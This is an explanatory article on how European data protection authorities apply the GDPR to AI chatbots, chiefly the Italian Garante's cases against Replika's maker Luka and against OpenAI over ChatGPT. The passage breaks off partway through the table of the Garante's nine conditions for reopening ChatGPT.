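# European data protection authorities and AI chatbots

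## How privacy law reaches a chatbot

A data protection authority is the independent public body that enforces privacy law in a European country. Since February 2023, several of these authorities have acted against the companies behind AI chatbots. Italy's authority, the Garante, was the first. It ordered the makers of the companion app Replika, and then of ChatGPT, to stop using Italian users' data. Many of the cases began with concern for children and fragile users, but the authorities' findings are about legal bases, privacy notices, age checks and sensitive data. Those are the subjects of the law they enforce, the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. The United Kingdom keeps its own version. The GDPR was not written with chatbots in mind, so how far it can protect people from psychological harm (dependence, distress,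 self-harm, a child's exposure to sexual content) depends on how its general rules apply to conversations.

### Who confides in chatbots

A companion chatbot is one that a company designs or sells as a friend, partner, character or confidant. *Wenn der neue Freund einem Konzern gehört* (2026), an article by the German digital rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, lists Replika, Character.AI and Nomi among the best known. Companies offer general chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, for any task, and people also turn to them for comfort. The group lists features that bind users to companion apps, including a human-like persona, displays of sympathy, lasting memory and constant availability, and finds weaker versions in general chatbots. Memory matters most for privacy law because it consists of personal data. For example, six weeks after a Replika user mentioned that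 a friend was visiting for a few days, the chatbot asked whether the friend had got home safely.

Ipsos BVA's *L'impact des usages de l'IA sur la santé mentale des jeunes européens* (2026) has the most detailed recent figures on emotional use. The polling company surveyed 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 online in four countries in January 2026, for the French data protection authority, the CNIL, and the insurer Groupe VYV. It found that 63% of respondents in Germany had used AI for intimate or personal matters, compared with 62% in Ireland, 54% in Sweden and 48% in France. The share was 35% among French children aged 11 and 12. The questions named ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, so the answers are mostly about general chatbots.

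"Intimate" was defined broadly enough to include asking for advice on a quarrel. Common Sense Media's *What Kids and Families Think About AI Across the EU* (2026) reports much lower figures, with 18% of teenagers using AI for personal advice and 5% for companionship. Parents had guessed 33% and 20%. Part of the gap between the two surveys must come from the ages covered and the wording, since "personal advice" is narrower than the four kinds of request that Ipsos BVA added together.

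Of the 475 French respondents who had taken personal problems to an AI, 61% regarded it at least partly as a confidant, 54% as a friend and 46% as a therapist, though only about 15% chose "totally" for any of these. *Les jeunes européens & l'IA conversationnelle* (2026), the CNIL's summary of the same survey, reports that the therapist figure rose to 70% among those who took personal problems to an AI every day.

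The people who confide most in chatbots are also among the most vulnerable. Of the young French respondents whose answers to a standard screening test suggested an anxiety disorder, 68% used AI for intimate matters. The French research institute CRÉDOC found that 40% of people who use AI for relationships or emotional support feel lonely always or often, compared with 18% of everyone else. Neither result shows whether the anxiety or loneliness came before the chatbot use. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre was still gathering evidence in July 2026 (*New research survey for young users of AI chatbots*, 2026).

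### One message

Suppose that an adult in an EU country, logged in to an account, types "I have stopped eating" into a chatbot. The sentence is personal data, because it is information about someone the company can identify. The GDPR exempts what people do with data in their purely private lives, but recital 18 denies that exemption to companies that supply the means. (Recitals are the numbered explanations that precede the articles. They guide interpretation and impose no duties.)

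The controller is the company that decides why and how to use the data, and it is responsible for what happens to that data. For ChatGPT users in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland, OpenAI's *Privacy Policy* (2024) names OpenAI Ireland Limited, in Dublin, as the controller. The policy does not cover content that OpenAI handles on behalf of business customers. So if the user had written to a companion app that runs on another company's model, the app's maker would normally be the controller, and the model's supplier would act on its instructions. The GDPR also applies to companies with no office in Europe if they offer services, paid or free, to people in the Union. Recital 23 treats the use of a local language or currency as a sign of such an offer.

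Every use of a user's message needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR, which include consent, performance of a contract and legitimate interest. Contract is the natural basis for generating the reply, because the user signed up for a service that answers messages and it cannot answer a message without processing it.

Training a later model on the sentence is another matter, since the user gets an answer either way. Chiara (2025), in a law journal, reports that OpenAI relied on legitimate interest for training and let users opt out of having their conversations included. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national authorities agree on common positions, explained how to test such a claim in the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The test has three steps:

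1. The interest must be lawful, precisely stated and real. Developing a conversational agent to assist users can qualify.
2. The use must be necessary. If a less intrusive method would do as well, the claim fails.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's.

The outcome of most chatbot disputes depends on the third step. The EDPB distinguishes data used only to tailor the service to one user from data used to change the model for everyone, and it asks what users could reasonably expect. Mentioning a use in the privacy policy is not enough by itself to make it one that users expect. The opinion also cites a 2023 judgment against Meta, in which the EU's Court of Justice doubted that "product improvement" could justify very extensive data use, particularly when the user is a child. A company can strengthen its case with safeguards the law does not already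 require, such as an unconditional opt-out before training starts. But an opt-out only helps people who know their data may be used for training, and only 32% of the young French respondents told Ipsos BVA that they knew what happens to the information they give to AI tools.

Article 9 forbids the use of special-category data, including data that reveal something about a person's physical or mental health, unless an exception applies. "I have stopped eating" could refer to a finished lunch, or to a religious fast, in which case it reveals religion, which Article 9 also protects. In a conversation about misery or body weight, it reveals a health problem. The EDPB cites the Court's rule that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the ban covers the whole set. This rule will apply to many long chat logs.

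Article 9's exceptions do not include contract or legitimate interest. The health-care exception requires a professional bound by secrecy, and the one for vital interests covers only people who are physically or legally unable to consent. That leaves explicit consent as the realistic option for a commercial chatbot, but a user does not give explicit consent by typing the sentence. On a strict reading, a company can have a sound Article 6 basis for replying and still break Article 9 by doing so. The same problem applies to protective features, since a filter that looks for signs of an eating disorder also processes health data. The EDPB's opinion does not resolve this. It expressly leaves aside special-category data, impact assessments and data protection by design, the three provisions most directly relevant to a message like this one.

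EU governments want to settle the Article 6 question. On 21 October 2026 they agreed, in the Council of the EU, to seek a new GDPR article that would let companies develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent, according to *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) from the German trade site KIberblick. The Council would keep the present definition of personal data, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. None of this is law, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position only in February 2027. A clause about legitimate interest would not by itself supply the exception that Article 9 requires.

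A model does not store the messages it is trained on as a database does, but the EDPB holds that personal data may remain "absorbed" in its parameters and that outsiders can sometimes extract the data. Whether the GDPR still applies to a given model therefore depends on evidence about that model.

The company has further duties whichever legal basis it picks. Under the transparency rules, it must tell users in plain language, when it collects their data, who the controller is, what the data are for, on which legal basis they are processed and how long they will be kept. Data minimisation limits the company to the data necessary for its purpose. A chatbot needs a user's message to reply to it, but it is debatable whether a companion chatbot still needs that message six months later. Article 25, on data protection by design, requires the company to build in safeguards from the start, in proportion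 to the risk, which here might mean keeping disclosures about health out of training. Article 35 requires a written impact assessment before any high-risk use, such as large-scale use of special-category data. The company must describe and justify the use, assess the risks to people and set out its countermeasures. If the risk remains high, it must consult the authority before it begins.

### If the user is 13

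Article 8 sets 16 as the age from which a child can consent alone to an online service's use of their data, and allows member states to go as low as 13. Belgium and Sweden chose 13, as did the United Kingdom. Italy chose 14 and France 15, while Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands kept 16. Below the national age, a parent must consent, and the company must make reasonable efforts to verify that the parent did.

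This age rule applies only to consent under Article 6. If the company relies on a contract, whether a 13-year-old could make one depends on national contract law. If it relies on legitimate interest, Article 6 requires it to take particular account of children, which makes training on the message harder to defend. The GDPR sets no age for the explicit consent required by Article 9.

No article of the GDPR explicitly requires a company to check how old its users are, but other obligations imply it. A company that cannot tell children from adults cannot apply Article 8, write a notice that a child would understand, or assess the risk to children. It can tell them apart through age assurance, which means any method of checking or estimating age, from a typed birth date to an identity document. The law does not specify how strict the method has to be.

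Recital 38 says children should be treated differently because they may be less aware of the risks and of their rights. But it also says parental consent should not be necessary for preventive or counselling services offered directly to a child, presumably because some children need help that they cannot ask for at home. A 13-year-old who has stopped eating may be one of them. However, a general chatbot would struggle to present itself as a counselling service, and a companion app that did so would face questions about whether it is competent to counsel.

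### Psychological harm in the text of the law

The GDPR protects more than secrecy. Under Article 1, it aims to protect people's fundamental rights and freedoms, "in particular" the right to data protection, and recital 2 lists the well-being of natural persons among its purposes. Those fundamental rights include the right to mental integrity in Article 3 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The EDPB itself connects this right to AI, warning that a model which recommends inappropriate content to vulnerable people may endanger their mental health. It wants controls on manipulative AI agents, especially human-like ones. It also accepts that AI can support mental integrity, so a company may count real benefits to users in its favour when interests are weighed.

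Recital 75 describes the risks that companies must consider, including physical, material and "non-material" damage. It also mentions the data of vulnerable people, especially children. The articles use similar language. The duties on design and impact assessment refer to risks to "the rights and freedoms of natural persons", which include more than leaks. Article 82 entitles people to compensation for non-material damage, and Article 83 makes the damage people suffered a factor in setting fines.

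All of this applies only if the harm comes from the use of personal data. The connection is obvious with a stolen medical file but debatable with a chatbot. A chatbot produces each reply by processing the user's own words, often together with stored memories of earlier ones, so a company that assesses the risks of a companion app and leaves out emotional dependence has arguably ignored the main effect of the processing. The counterargument is that a cruel novel can also distress its reader, and nobody would call that distress a data protection problem. On this view, the words cause the harm, and it is incidental that software used personal data to choose them. The first argument is stronger where the product relies on memory and personalisation, and much weaker where a chatbot gives a stranger one bad answer.

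The GDPR does not require a chatbot's answers to be safe. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025) cites the case of a user with an eating disorder who received advice on losing weight. Suppose our user gets the same reply from a company with a valid legal basis, explicit consent, a clear notice and a careful impact assessment. An authority would struggle to name an article that the reply breaches. The accuracy principle concerns facts about a person, not the quality of advice. The fairness principle is more relevant, since the EDPB counts "unjustifiably detrimental" processing as unfair. A company that used a record of someone's distress to keep them talking could well breach that principle, but it is a poor fit for a single bad answer.

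Krook is more worried about slow harm, in which a chatbot reinforces a low mood over weeks or months through conversations that each look insignificant. He argues that telling people they are talking to a machine does not stop them from bonding with it. Privacy notices are similarly limited because they cover where a user's messages go, but not how the replies may affect the user.

### What an authority can do, and which one may do it

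Article 58 gives every authority the same set of powers. The ones that matter for chatbots run roughly from the mildest to the most severe:

| Power | What the authority does with it |
|---|---|
| Information request | Makes the company hand over what the inquiry needs |
| Warning | Tells the company that a planned use of data is likely to break the law |
| Reprimand | Finds that the company has broken the law, with no further penalty |
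| Compliance order | Makes the company change a practice, if need be in a set way and by a set date |
| Limitation, temporary or permanent | Restricts or bans a use of data |
| Fine | Makes the company pay, alone or on top of another measure |

For a chatbot, the ranking of the last two is debatable. The service cannot run without processing what users type, so a full ban on using their data takes it offline in that country. A large company may prefer to pay a fine.

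The maximum fine is €10 million or 2% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of the rules on children's consent, design and impact assessments. It rises to €20 million or 4% for defying an order or for breaches of the basic principles, the legal bases, Article 9 or the transparency rules. The lower maximum therefore applies to the duties that come closest to protecting vulnerable users. A company can challenge any binding decision in the courts of the authority's country. Users can challenge the rejection of a complaint in the same courts, and they can also sue the company directly.

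Which authority may act depends on where the company is established. Under the one-stop-shop, a company established in the EU answers for cross-border data use mainly to one lead authority, in the country of its main or only EU establishment. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the authorities cannot agree, the EDPB makes a binding decision on the dispute. If a company has no EU establishment, every authority can proceed against it on its own territory. The Garante could therefore act alone against Replika and ChatGPT in early 2023. The United Kingdom has been outside the arrangement since it left the EU, and its authority makes its own decisions.

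Under Article 66, an authority that sees an urgent need to protect people's rights may bypass the lead authority and impose provisional measures at once. These can apply only within its own country and for three months at most. If the authority thinks final measures are urgently needed, it can ask the EDPB for an urgent opinion or a binding decision.

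## Replika in Italy

Replika is a companion chatbot that the San Francisco company Luka launched in 2017, according to Insurance Journal's *Italy’s Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika’s Developer $5.6 Million* (2025). Users design an avatar and choose whether it acts as a friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. Basic chat is free. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that a subscription at the time cost $19.99 a month and added roles such as partner and spouse, and that roughly half of all users were in a romantic relationship with their avatar. Until February 2023, subscribers could also use Replika for erotic role-play.

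The Garante's case against Luka took 26 months, from an urgent order in February 2023 to a fine of €5 million in April 2025.

### The urgent order

After journalists had tested Replika and described the results in detail, the Garante opened an inquiry on its own initiative. On 2 February 2023 its president alone signed an urgent order, the *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), under an internal rule for cases that cannot wait for the authority's board to meet. He cited the tests without naming the outlets and wrote that they had pointed to concrete risks for minors and for people in a fragile emotional state.

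The Garante had also checked the app. The registration form asked for a name, an email address and a gender, but no age. When a user explicitly said they were a minor, the app did not block the conversation, and the chatbot gave replies that the Garante considered clearly at odds with the protection children are entitled to. Reviews in the two main app stores complained of sexually inappropriate content.

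Luka's documents were inconsistent about who could use Replika. Both app stores rated it for people over 17. The terms of service barred children under 13 and required other users under 18 to have a parent's permission. The privacy policy mentioned only children under 13 and encouraged parents to supervise their children's internet use.

One passage of the order addresses psychological effects. Luka advertised Replika as able to improve users' mood and emotional well-being, calm their anxiety and teach them to cope with stress. The Garante reasoned that because these features mostly act on a person's mood, they could increase the risks for fragile users. This is plausible, but the Garante cited no research for it, and De Freitas and colleagues mention studies in which Replika users reported less loneliness and fewer suicidal thoughts.

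The Garante's legal reasoning started from the privacy policy, which contained so little information about the use of data, particularly children's data, that the Garante could not identify the legal basis for each use. A contract could not be the basis for processing minors' data, because under Italian law minors cannot enter into one for a service that collects so much of their personal data. The Garante concluded that Luka had breached Articles 5, 6, 8, 9 and 25 of the GDPR, which cover the basic principles, legal bases, children's consent, special-category data and data protection by design.

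The Italian data protection authority then temporarily restricted Luka's use of data about anyone in Italy, with immediate effect. Adults also lost the service because, without an age check, Luka could not tell them from minors. The company had 20 days to report the steps it had taken to comply. Defying the order would have been a criminal offence and grounds for a fine.

### Luka's replies and the six conditions

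Luka blocked the app and the website in Italy and spent the spring of 2023 trying to have the order lifted. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), the final decision in the case, summarizes Luka's letters. Luka maintained that Replika was for adults only and that a contract was the legal basis for processing the conversations. It said it did not use them for advertising or share them beyond its essential service providers. It also denied collecting special-category data. Luka argued that users who mentioned their health or sex life did so spontaneously and thereby gave explicit consent, which is a disputed reading of the law.

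Luka described an age gate to protect minors, which required a date of birth and imposed a waiting period on anyone who failed it. It was also working on software to identify minors from their writing. In a letter of 8 May 2023, it added that the mobile app had kept out under-18s even before the order, which contradicted what the Garante had seen on the registration form. It also described filters for harmful content that recognise phrases associated with self-harm, insults or murder and prompt the model to change the subject or offer self-help resources.

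After a hearing on 31 May, Luka offered to end sexual conversations for users in Italy. It proposed a free version and a paid one with romantic but not sexual content, with the payment card serving as a further check on age.

On 22 June 2023 the Garante suspended its order on six conditions. Luka had to:

1. show users in Italy an updated privacy policy before they registered and before they used the service;
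2. put an age gate on every registration page;
3. add a cooling-off period, so that minors who failed the age gate could not simply enter another date of birth;
4. give users in Italy a simple way to object to the use of their data and to see, correct or delete them;
5. submit a plan for keeping out under-18s, possibly with language analysis that would block them later;
6. submit a plan for letting users flag inappropriate replies so that the chatbot would not repeat them.

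None of these conditions addresses emotional dependence, the claims about improving mood, or what the chatbot may tell an adult in distress, although fragile users were one of the two groups the Garante had acted to protect. Only the flagging tool deals with the content of replies, and it relies on users to recognise bad ones. On 14 July Luka wrote that it had met all six conditions and would apply the measures in Italy once the service resumed.

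### From the order to the decision

The Garante sent Luka formal charges on 27 February 2024. They concerned the state of the service on 2 February 2023, the day of the urgent order, so later improvements could not undo a breach. Luka neither replied nor asked for a hearing. The Garante therefore decided on its own evidence and Luka's earlier letters, and upheld most of the charges on 10 April 2025. The list of alleged breaches had changed along the way:

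| Subject | Urgent order, 2023 | Formal charges, 2024 | Decision, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal bases (Article 6) | Alleged | Charged | Breach |
| Privacy notice (Articles 12 and 13) | Article 13 alleged | Charged | Breach |
| Age checks (Articles 5, 24 and 25) | Articles 5 and 25 alleged | Charged | Breach |
| Consent, including children's (Articles 7 and 8) | Article 8 alleged | Charged | Dropped |
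| Special-category data (Article 9) | Alleged | Not charged | No finding |

The Garante initially alleged a breach of Article 9 but left it out of the charges without giving a reason, even though users tell Replika about their moods, illnesses and sexual lives. It therefore never answered Luka's argument in this case that people consent by confiding in the chatbot. The Garante also did not charge Luka under the rules on impact assessments, although the assessment Luka supplied was undated and unsigned.

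### Legal bases that nobody had written down

The Garante held that Luka had not identified, by 2 February 2023, which legal basis applied to which processing operation. This finding is narrower than the report in Insurance Journal, drawing on Reuters, that Replika "lacked a legal basis" for processing users' data. The privacy policy in force stated that Luka processed data when the service required it, when users had consented, or when data protection law "otherwise authorized" it, but did not connect any of these grounds with a particular use. The last ground is not on the GDPR's list, which includes legal obligation but not general authorisation.

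Luka later distinguished more clearly between two uses of personal data. It relied on contract for "Chatbot Interaction", which means generating replies and running the account, and on legitimate interest for "Model Development", which means improving the language model. Its impact assessment made the same distinction, but the document was undated, so it was not proof that Luka had considered the question before the order. The assessment also cited legitimate interest without any of the arguments that the three-step test requires.

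The Garante expressly left it to another investigation to decide whether contract and legitimate interest would have been sufficient. Luka rewrote its privacy policy, which ended the breach the Garante had found, and the Garante required nothing further on this point.

The breach was partly a matter of paperwork. But if Luka had not settled on a legal basis for training on intimate conversations, it is hard to see how it could have weighed its own interests against its users' before training began.

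### A notice that misinformed

The privacy notice was only in English. It did not distinguish the data uses needed for conversation from those for training, gave no storage period, and did not make clear that Replika was for adults. The Garante also objected to two statements as misleading to users.

One passage in Luka's privacy notice gave users the impression that the company made automated decisions about them with legal or similarly serious effects, which Luka denied doing. Another told them that by using the service they agreed to the transfer of their data to the United States. This was true in the ordinary sense, since Luka stored the data on servers there. But not all data sent abroad counts as a "transfer" under the GDPR, and Luka argued that it made no transfer in the legal sense because it collected the data directly from users. The Garante accepted this and held the notice misleading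 for suggesting otherwise. The correction may be legally sound, but the original statement was more useful to users who wanted to know where their data went.

In April 2025 the notice, last updated in February 2024, was still only in English. It still gave no precise storage periods and contained the misleading suggestion about transfers. The Garante ordered Luka to correct all this within 30 days.

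In *Smoke Screens and Scapegoats*, Piispanen, Myllyviita and colleagues (2024) at the University of Vaasa in Finland took a user's perspective and compared Replika's privacy policy, terms and cookie policy with press reports and other public sources. They concluded that the company's documents and the public sources did not fully match. They found that Luka collects every message a user sends or receives, including photos, videos and voice messages, along with details such as work status and pronouns.

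One of the researchers also asked Luka for a copy of his own data on 28 March. Luka passed the request to the relevant department on 2 April, but he had received nothing by 10 August. The GDPR allows one month for an answer, or three in complicated cases. A single request is weak evidence of Luka's general practice, and the researchers had deliberately picked an app with a bad reputation. But the Garante had told Luka to make the right of access, among others, easy to exercise in Italy.

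### How unsuitable replies became surplus data

The Garante addressed the unsuitable replies by examining what data Luka collected. It accepted Luka's statement that Replika was for adults, so the purpose of the processing was to serve adults and required only their data. Without an age check, Luka systematically collected minors' data as well. This exceeded what the purpose required and breached the principle of data minimisation in Article 5.

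Articles 24 and 25, which require companies to guard against risks, connected this surplus with the conversations. Luka did not check users' ages at registration or block users who revealed they were minors. The Garante inferred that Luka had never assessed what might happen if minors signed up. They could receive replies unsuited to their development, including sexually explicit ones, and the legal breach was the lack of a safeguard against that risk.

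In the Garante's view, the lack of an agreed European standard for age checks did not excuse Luka, because a company that relies on a contract must verify that the user is able to enter into one.

The reasoning is ingenious but odd. Minimisation usually limits how much data a company collects about each person, but here it limits whose data the company may hold. To comply, Luka had to collect an additional piece of data from everyone, their date of birth. Minors' data would have been just as excessive if the chatbot had discussed only harmless subjects with them. The argument also depends on Luka's own age limit. If Luka had accepted 15-year-olds, their data would have fallen within the purpose, and only the duty to design for their safety would have remained.

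Age checks also do not protect depressed adults. When the urgent order came out, Robert Grosvenor of the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal told Reuters that age verification could protect some of the most vulnerable groups but would not address other risks of AI services, such as bias and discrimination (*Italy bans US-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data*). Age checks do not address emotional dependence either.

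The Garante cited cases of self-harm linked to the use of the chatbot as evidence of how serious the missing age check was. Foreign media had reported the cases, and they had come before judicial authorities. The Garante gave no names, dates or ages and did not find that Replika had caused any of the self-harm.

Following a binding EDPB decision from 2021, the Garante treats the breach of a specific duty, such as data protection by design, as also a breach of the general principle behind it only if the case is serious enough. The reports of self-harm and the press reports that had started the inquiry helped persuade the Garante that the Replika case was serious enough. This can affect the fine, because only the breach of a principle falls under the higher maximum.

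These cases are serious, but they are weak evidence about the lack of an age check, because nothing in the decision shows that the people who harmed themselves were minors. If they were adults, an age check would not have kept them out. How the chatbot responds when someone talks about self-harm is more relevant. Luka had described its filters for that situation, and the Garante summarised the description without assessing whether the filters worked.

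### The charges on children's consent

The Garante dropped the charges on consent, including the one under Article 8, which covers children's consent to online services. It wrote that its investigation had shown that Replika "was not, and is not, offered to minors". Luka was therefore presumed not to use children's data and did not need a legal basis for doing so.

This is hard to reconcile with the terms of service that the Garante had quoted in 2023, which allowed a 15-year-old to use Replika with a parent's permission. Under those terms, Luka did need a legal basis for processing teenagers' data, and the charge under Article 8 deserved an answer. The Garante blamed the confusion on a mistake in the privacy policy and did not discuss the parental permission clause again.

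The authority therefore treated minors' data as present when it assessed minimisation, but presumed they were absent when it assessed consent. This is defensible if a company bans minors, because it is then sensible to require the company to keep them out rather than to collect valid consent from those who get in anyway. But the terms did not actually ban anybody over 12.

### The age check two years later

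Luka introduced an age gate after the order, but the Garante found in technical checks for its 2025 decision that minors could easily get around it. A child who registered with a false date of birth could later enter the real one in the profile section and keep using the app. The 24-hour cooling-off period did not work in a browser's incognito mode. After failing the first check, a user could register with a different email address, even a nonexistent one.

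The language analysis was also weaker than the Garante had wanted. It reacted only when users stated unequivocally that they were under 18, and the app then asked them to confirm that they were adults. Luka had described this mechanism in July 2023, saying that it would ask users to reconfirm their age "when users identify themselves as under the age of 18". The Garante expected the app to respond to other clear signs as well. In March 2023, Luka had also spoken of shutting out likely minors until they proved their age by more robust means, but the system the Garante tested did not do that.

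The Garante welcomed a new feature that let users flag replies as inappropriate, but could not tell what happened after a reply was flagged. It gave Luka 30 days to fix the age check and 60 days to report back. It did not require identity documents or any particular technology. All the flaws it listed could be fixed in a system that relies on a typed date of birth, so Luka could in principle comply and still admit any child who lies consistently about their age.

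### The Dutch establishment

In its letter of 8 May 2023, Luka claimed to have an establishment in the Netherlands whose employees took part in decisions about the product and its language models. If that had been right, the Dutch authority would have led the case under the one-stop-shop.

The Garante rejected Luka's claim to have a Dutch establishment for lack of proof. Luka had not given the name or registered office of any Dutch company, so the Garante could not ask its Dutch counterpart to investigate. Luka also sent no articles of association or extract from a commercial register. Its privacy policies had never mentioned the Netherlands, and its terms of service described a company incorporated in Delaware and operating from San Francisco. According to the Garante, Luka also contradicted itself in the same letter, citing the Dutch establishment to explain why it had not appointed a representative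 in the EU and the absence of such an establishment to explain why it made no data transfers.

The Garante applied the GDPR to Luka as a foreign company that offered its service to people in the Union. It treated Luka's statement that it had promptly blocked access from Italy as proof of this, which is the weaker part of the reasoning.

A block proves that people in Italy could use Replika, but it doesn't prove that Luka had tried to attract them. If anything, the English-only notice suggests that the offer wasn't aimed at Italians. But Luka could hardly raise this objection while claiming to have an establishment in the Netherlands, which would have brought it under the GDPR anyway.

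### The fine, the appeal and the second investigation

The Garante's press release of 19 May 2025 put the fine at €5 million. The EDPB's summary of the case gives the same figure and lists the articles that Luka infringed. The published decision contains neither the amount nor the reasons for it. According to a note on the document, the Garante has replaced several passages with the word *omissis*, and publication of the fining order is an additional penalty that does not apply while a court challenge is pending.

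Outsiders cannot tell what turnover the Garante assumed, or whether the reports of self-harm increased the fine. The fine was no more than a quarter of the maximum for breaches of the basic principles. The announcement alone does not make the fine final, because a court can annul it, as an Italian court did with the Garante's fine against OpenAI over ChatGPT.

In the same press release, the Garante announced a second investigation, into how Luka trains the model behind Replika. It began by requesting information about risk assessments, the kinds of data used, how the data is protected during development and training, and any steps to anonymize it. The investigation concerns whether Luka's legal bases are valid, which the 2025 decision left open.

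Luka had already described its training process in 2023, in the letters that the Garante summarised. It said that it collected users' reactions to replies (such as "love" or "offensive"), their ratings of whole conversations, and snippets of conversation for context. It said that it then removed names, addresses and other identifiers and shuffled the snippets. On this basis, Luka said that it did not use personal data to develop the model.

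That claim has two problems. Removing identifiers from a conversation is itself a use of personal data and needs a legal basis. A snippet about an unusual illness or a family quarrel may also still identify someone after the names are removed, so whether the result is anonymous depends on evidence that the Garante has now requested.

### The end of erotic role-play

The best-known effect of the case was Luka's removal of erotic role-play from Replika worldwide in early February 2023, which the Garante never ordered. Luka did not tell users beforehand. Avatars that had taken part in sexual conversation now answered "let's change the subject". De Freitas and colleagues report that users wrote of heartbreak and sexual rejection, and that Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March Luka let people who had signed up before 1 February return to the earlier version.

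The Garante had ordered Luka to stop using the data of people in Italy. The order did not mention role-play as a feature and had no force outside Italy. Luka complied by blocking access from Italy. In March, while the order was still in force and before the Garante had set any conditions, Luka brought role-play back for existing users. This is the clearest sign that it did not have to change the product elsewhere.

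The order probably prompted the change. De Freitas and colleagues describe the removal as a response to it, and the timing fits. In its 31 March letter asking the Garante to lift the order, Luka also listed the restriction on sexual content among its measures, although it had reason to present the change as a concession. The order gave Luka a motive, but Luka chose a worldwide, unannounced removal over narrower options such as an age check for everyone who wanted sexual content.

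The main evidence of distress comes from Reddit. De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts that 3,784 users made on Replika forums in January and February 2023, and used software to classify the tone of each post. After 3 February, positive posts rose from 24 to 60 a day and negative posts from 23 to 141. The negative share rose by 11 percentage points, whereas it fell by one point in the same weeks of 2022. It also did not rise after another Replika update in June 2023.

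Posts with expressions such as "I want to die" or "I feel alone" increased from 4 to 63. Their share of all posts rose fivefold, but from a very low level (0.13% to 0.65%). Posts that mentioned a refund rose from 3 to 321, so by this measure anger about money was much more common than signs of a mental health crisis.

The software also made many mistakes. When two of the researchers read 100 posts that it had labelled as sad, they found explicit sadness in 65. In 60, the writers connected it with changes in their Replika, and in 40 with its complete loss. This reading is the best evidence that the altered avatar upset people, rather than the news from Italy. The order became public at about the same time as the change, so the daily counts cannot separate their effects. The researchers acknowledge that the Reddit data cannot establish causation. People who post on Replika forums are also probably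 more attached to the app than the average user.

An experiment with 320 users of various companion apps tested whether a change in a companion's behavior causes mourning. Some participants imagined an update that made their companion cold and rejecting, and others imagined an update that changed nothing. Mourning ratings averaged 51 out of 100 for the cold update and 8 for the update that changed nothing. When participants could return to the old version, the rating for the cold update fell to 39. This supports Luka's decision to restore the earlier Replika, but suggests that restoration repairs only part of the damage.

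Another experiment, with 302 users, found that people can mourn a companion even when the change is not a restriction. Mourning averaged 14 when nothing changed, 21 when the companion became better at language, and 40 when it could talk to thousands of people and love hundreds of them at once. An upgrade that no authority asked for can therefore upset users too. Both experiments measured what people expected to feel in an imagined situation, not whether their mental health declined.

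*Alignment Is Not Enough* (Pasandi and Pasandi, 2026) states that Italian regulators banned Replika after users reported emotional dependence and grief. But the order was based on the tests, the missing age check, the sexual content and the risk to minors and fragile people, and the grief on the forums came afterwards. The paper also credits De Freitas and colleagues with causal evidence that mental health measurably deteriorated, which is more than the experiments can support.

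Other research confirms that changes to the software can badly distress users. The Debrief's *She Was and Is Pregnant with My Babies* describes a peer-reviewed study of people in romantic relationships with Replika, some of whom had emotional breakdowns after an update abruptly changed their partners' behaviour. One 66-year-old man said he could not live a happy life without his Replika partner.

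The answer is different for users in Italy, who lost the whole service as a direct result of the order. De Freitas and colleagues did not analyse these users separately. The closest evidence is a survey in which 120 Replika users, recruited with the help of the company's chief executive, imagined that various things in their lives no longer existed. They expected to mourn Replika (64 out of 100) less than a pet (75) but more than a favourite brand (47), app, car or voice assistant.

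If Italian users felt anything similar, the order hurt some of the fragile people the Garante wanted to protect, and it gave them no time to prepare. A gentler order might have let existing adult users stay while Luka built an age check, but without one, nobody could tell which users were adults.

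## ChatGPT in Italy

Eight weeks after its urgent order against Replika, the Garante used the same emergency procedure against ChatGPT, a much larger service. ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy in March 2023, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that fined ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, €15 million. In March 2026 a court in Rome annulled that decision without examining whether OpenAI had broken the law.

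### The bug and the urgent order

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other users' conversations in place of their own. OpenAI traced the fault to a bug in an open-source software library. The system that queues prompts and replies had duplicated some traffic and attached it to the wrong users' queues. The bug also exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of 1.2% of the subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, who were active during a nine-hour window. They included up to 440 people in Italy. OpenAI fixed the bug the same day.

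OpenAI reported the breach to the Irish data protection authority on 23 March and wrote to the affected users on 24 March. On the same day it incorporated a subsidiary in Dublin, OpenAI Ireland, which it said it had been preparing before the breach. It did not report the breach to the Garante, which learned of it from the press.

The Garante's president signed an urgent order on 30 March that temporarily restricted OpenAI's use of data about people in Italy. The bug had prompted the inquiry, but the Garante's complaints went well beyond it:

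- OpenAI did not properly inform users, or the other people whose data it had collected, about what it did with the data.
- It had no legal basis for training its models on personal data.
- ChatGPT sometimes made false statements about people.
- OpenAI did not check users' ages, although it meant the service for people over 13, so children could receive replies unsuited to their development.

OpenAI responded by blocking access from Italy, as the marketing news site PPC Land (2026) recounts in its chronology of the case.

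### Nine conditions for reopening

The Garante agreed to suspend the restriction if OpenAI met nine conditions (*Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023*, 2023). OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven, and ChatGPT returned to Italy that month.

| What the Garante required | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 1. Tell users and non-users how it trains models on their data | Explained training in its privacy policy and help pages |
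| 2. Let people in Italy object to the use of data about them that it obtained from third parties | Put a form for objections and deletion online for users in Europe |
| 3. Correct false statements about people, or delete the data if correction is impossible | Accepted requests by email or form while it researched ways to correct the model |
| 4. Show users the privacy notice before they register | Added links to the home, login and registration pages |
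| 5. Stop citing contract as the legal basis for training, and choose consent or legitimate interest | Chose legitimate interest |
| 6. Let users object to training on their conversations | Offered an opt-out form |
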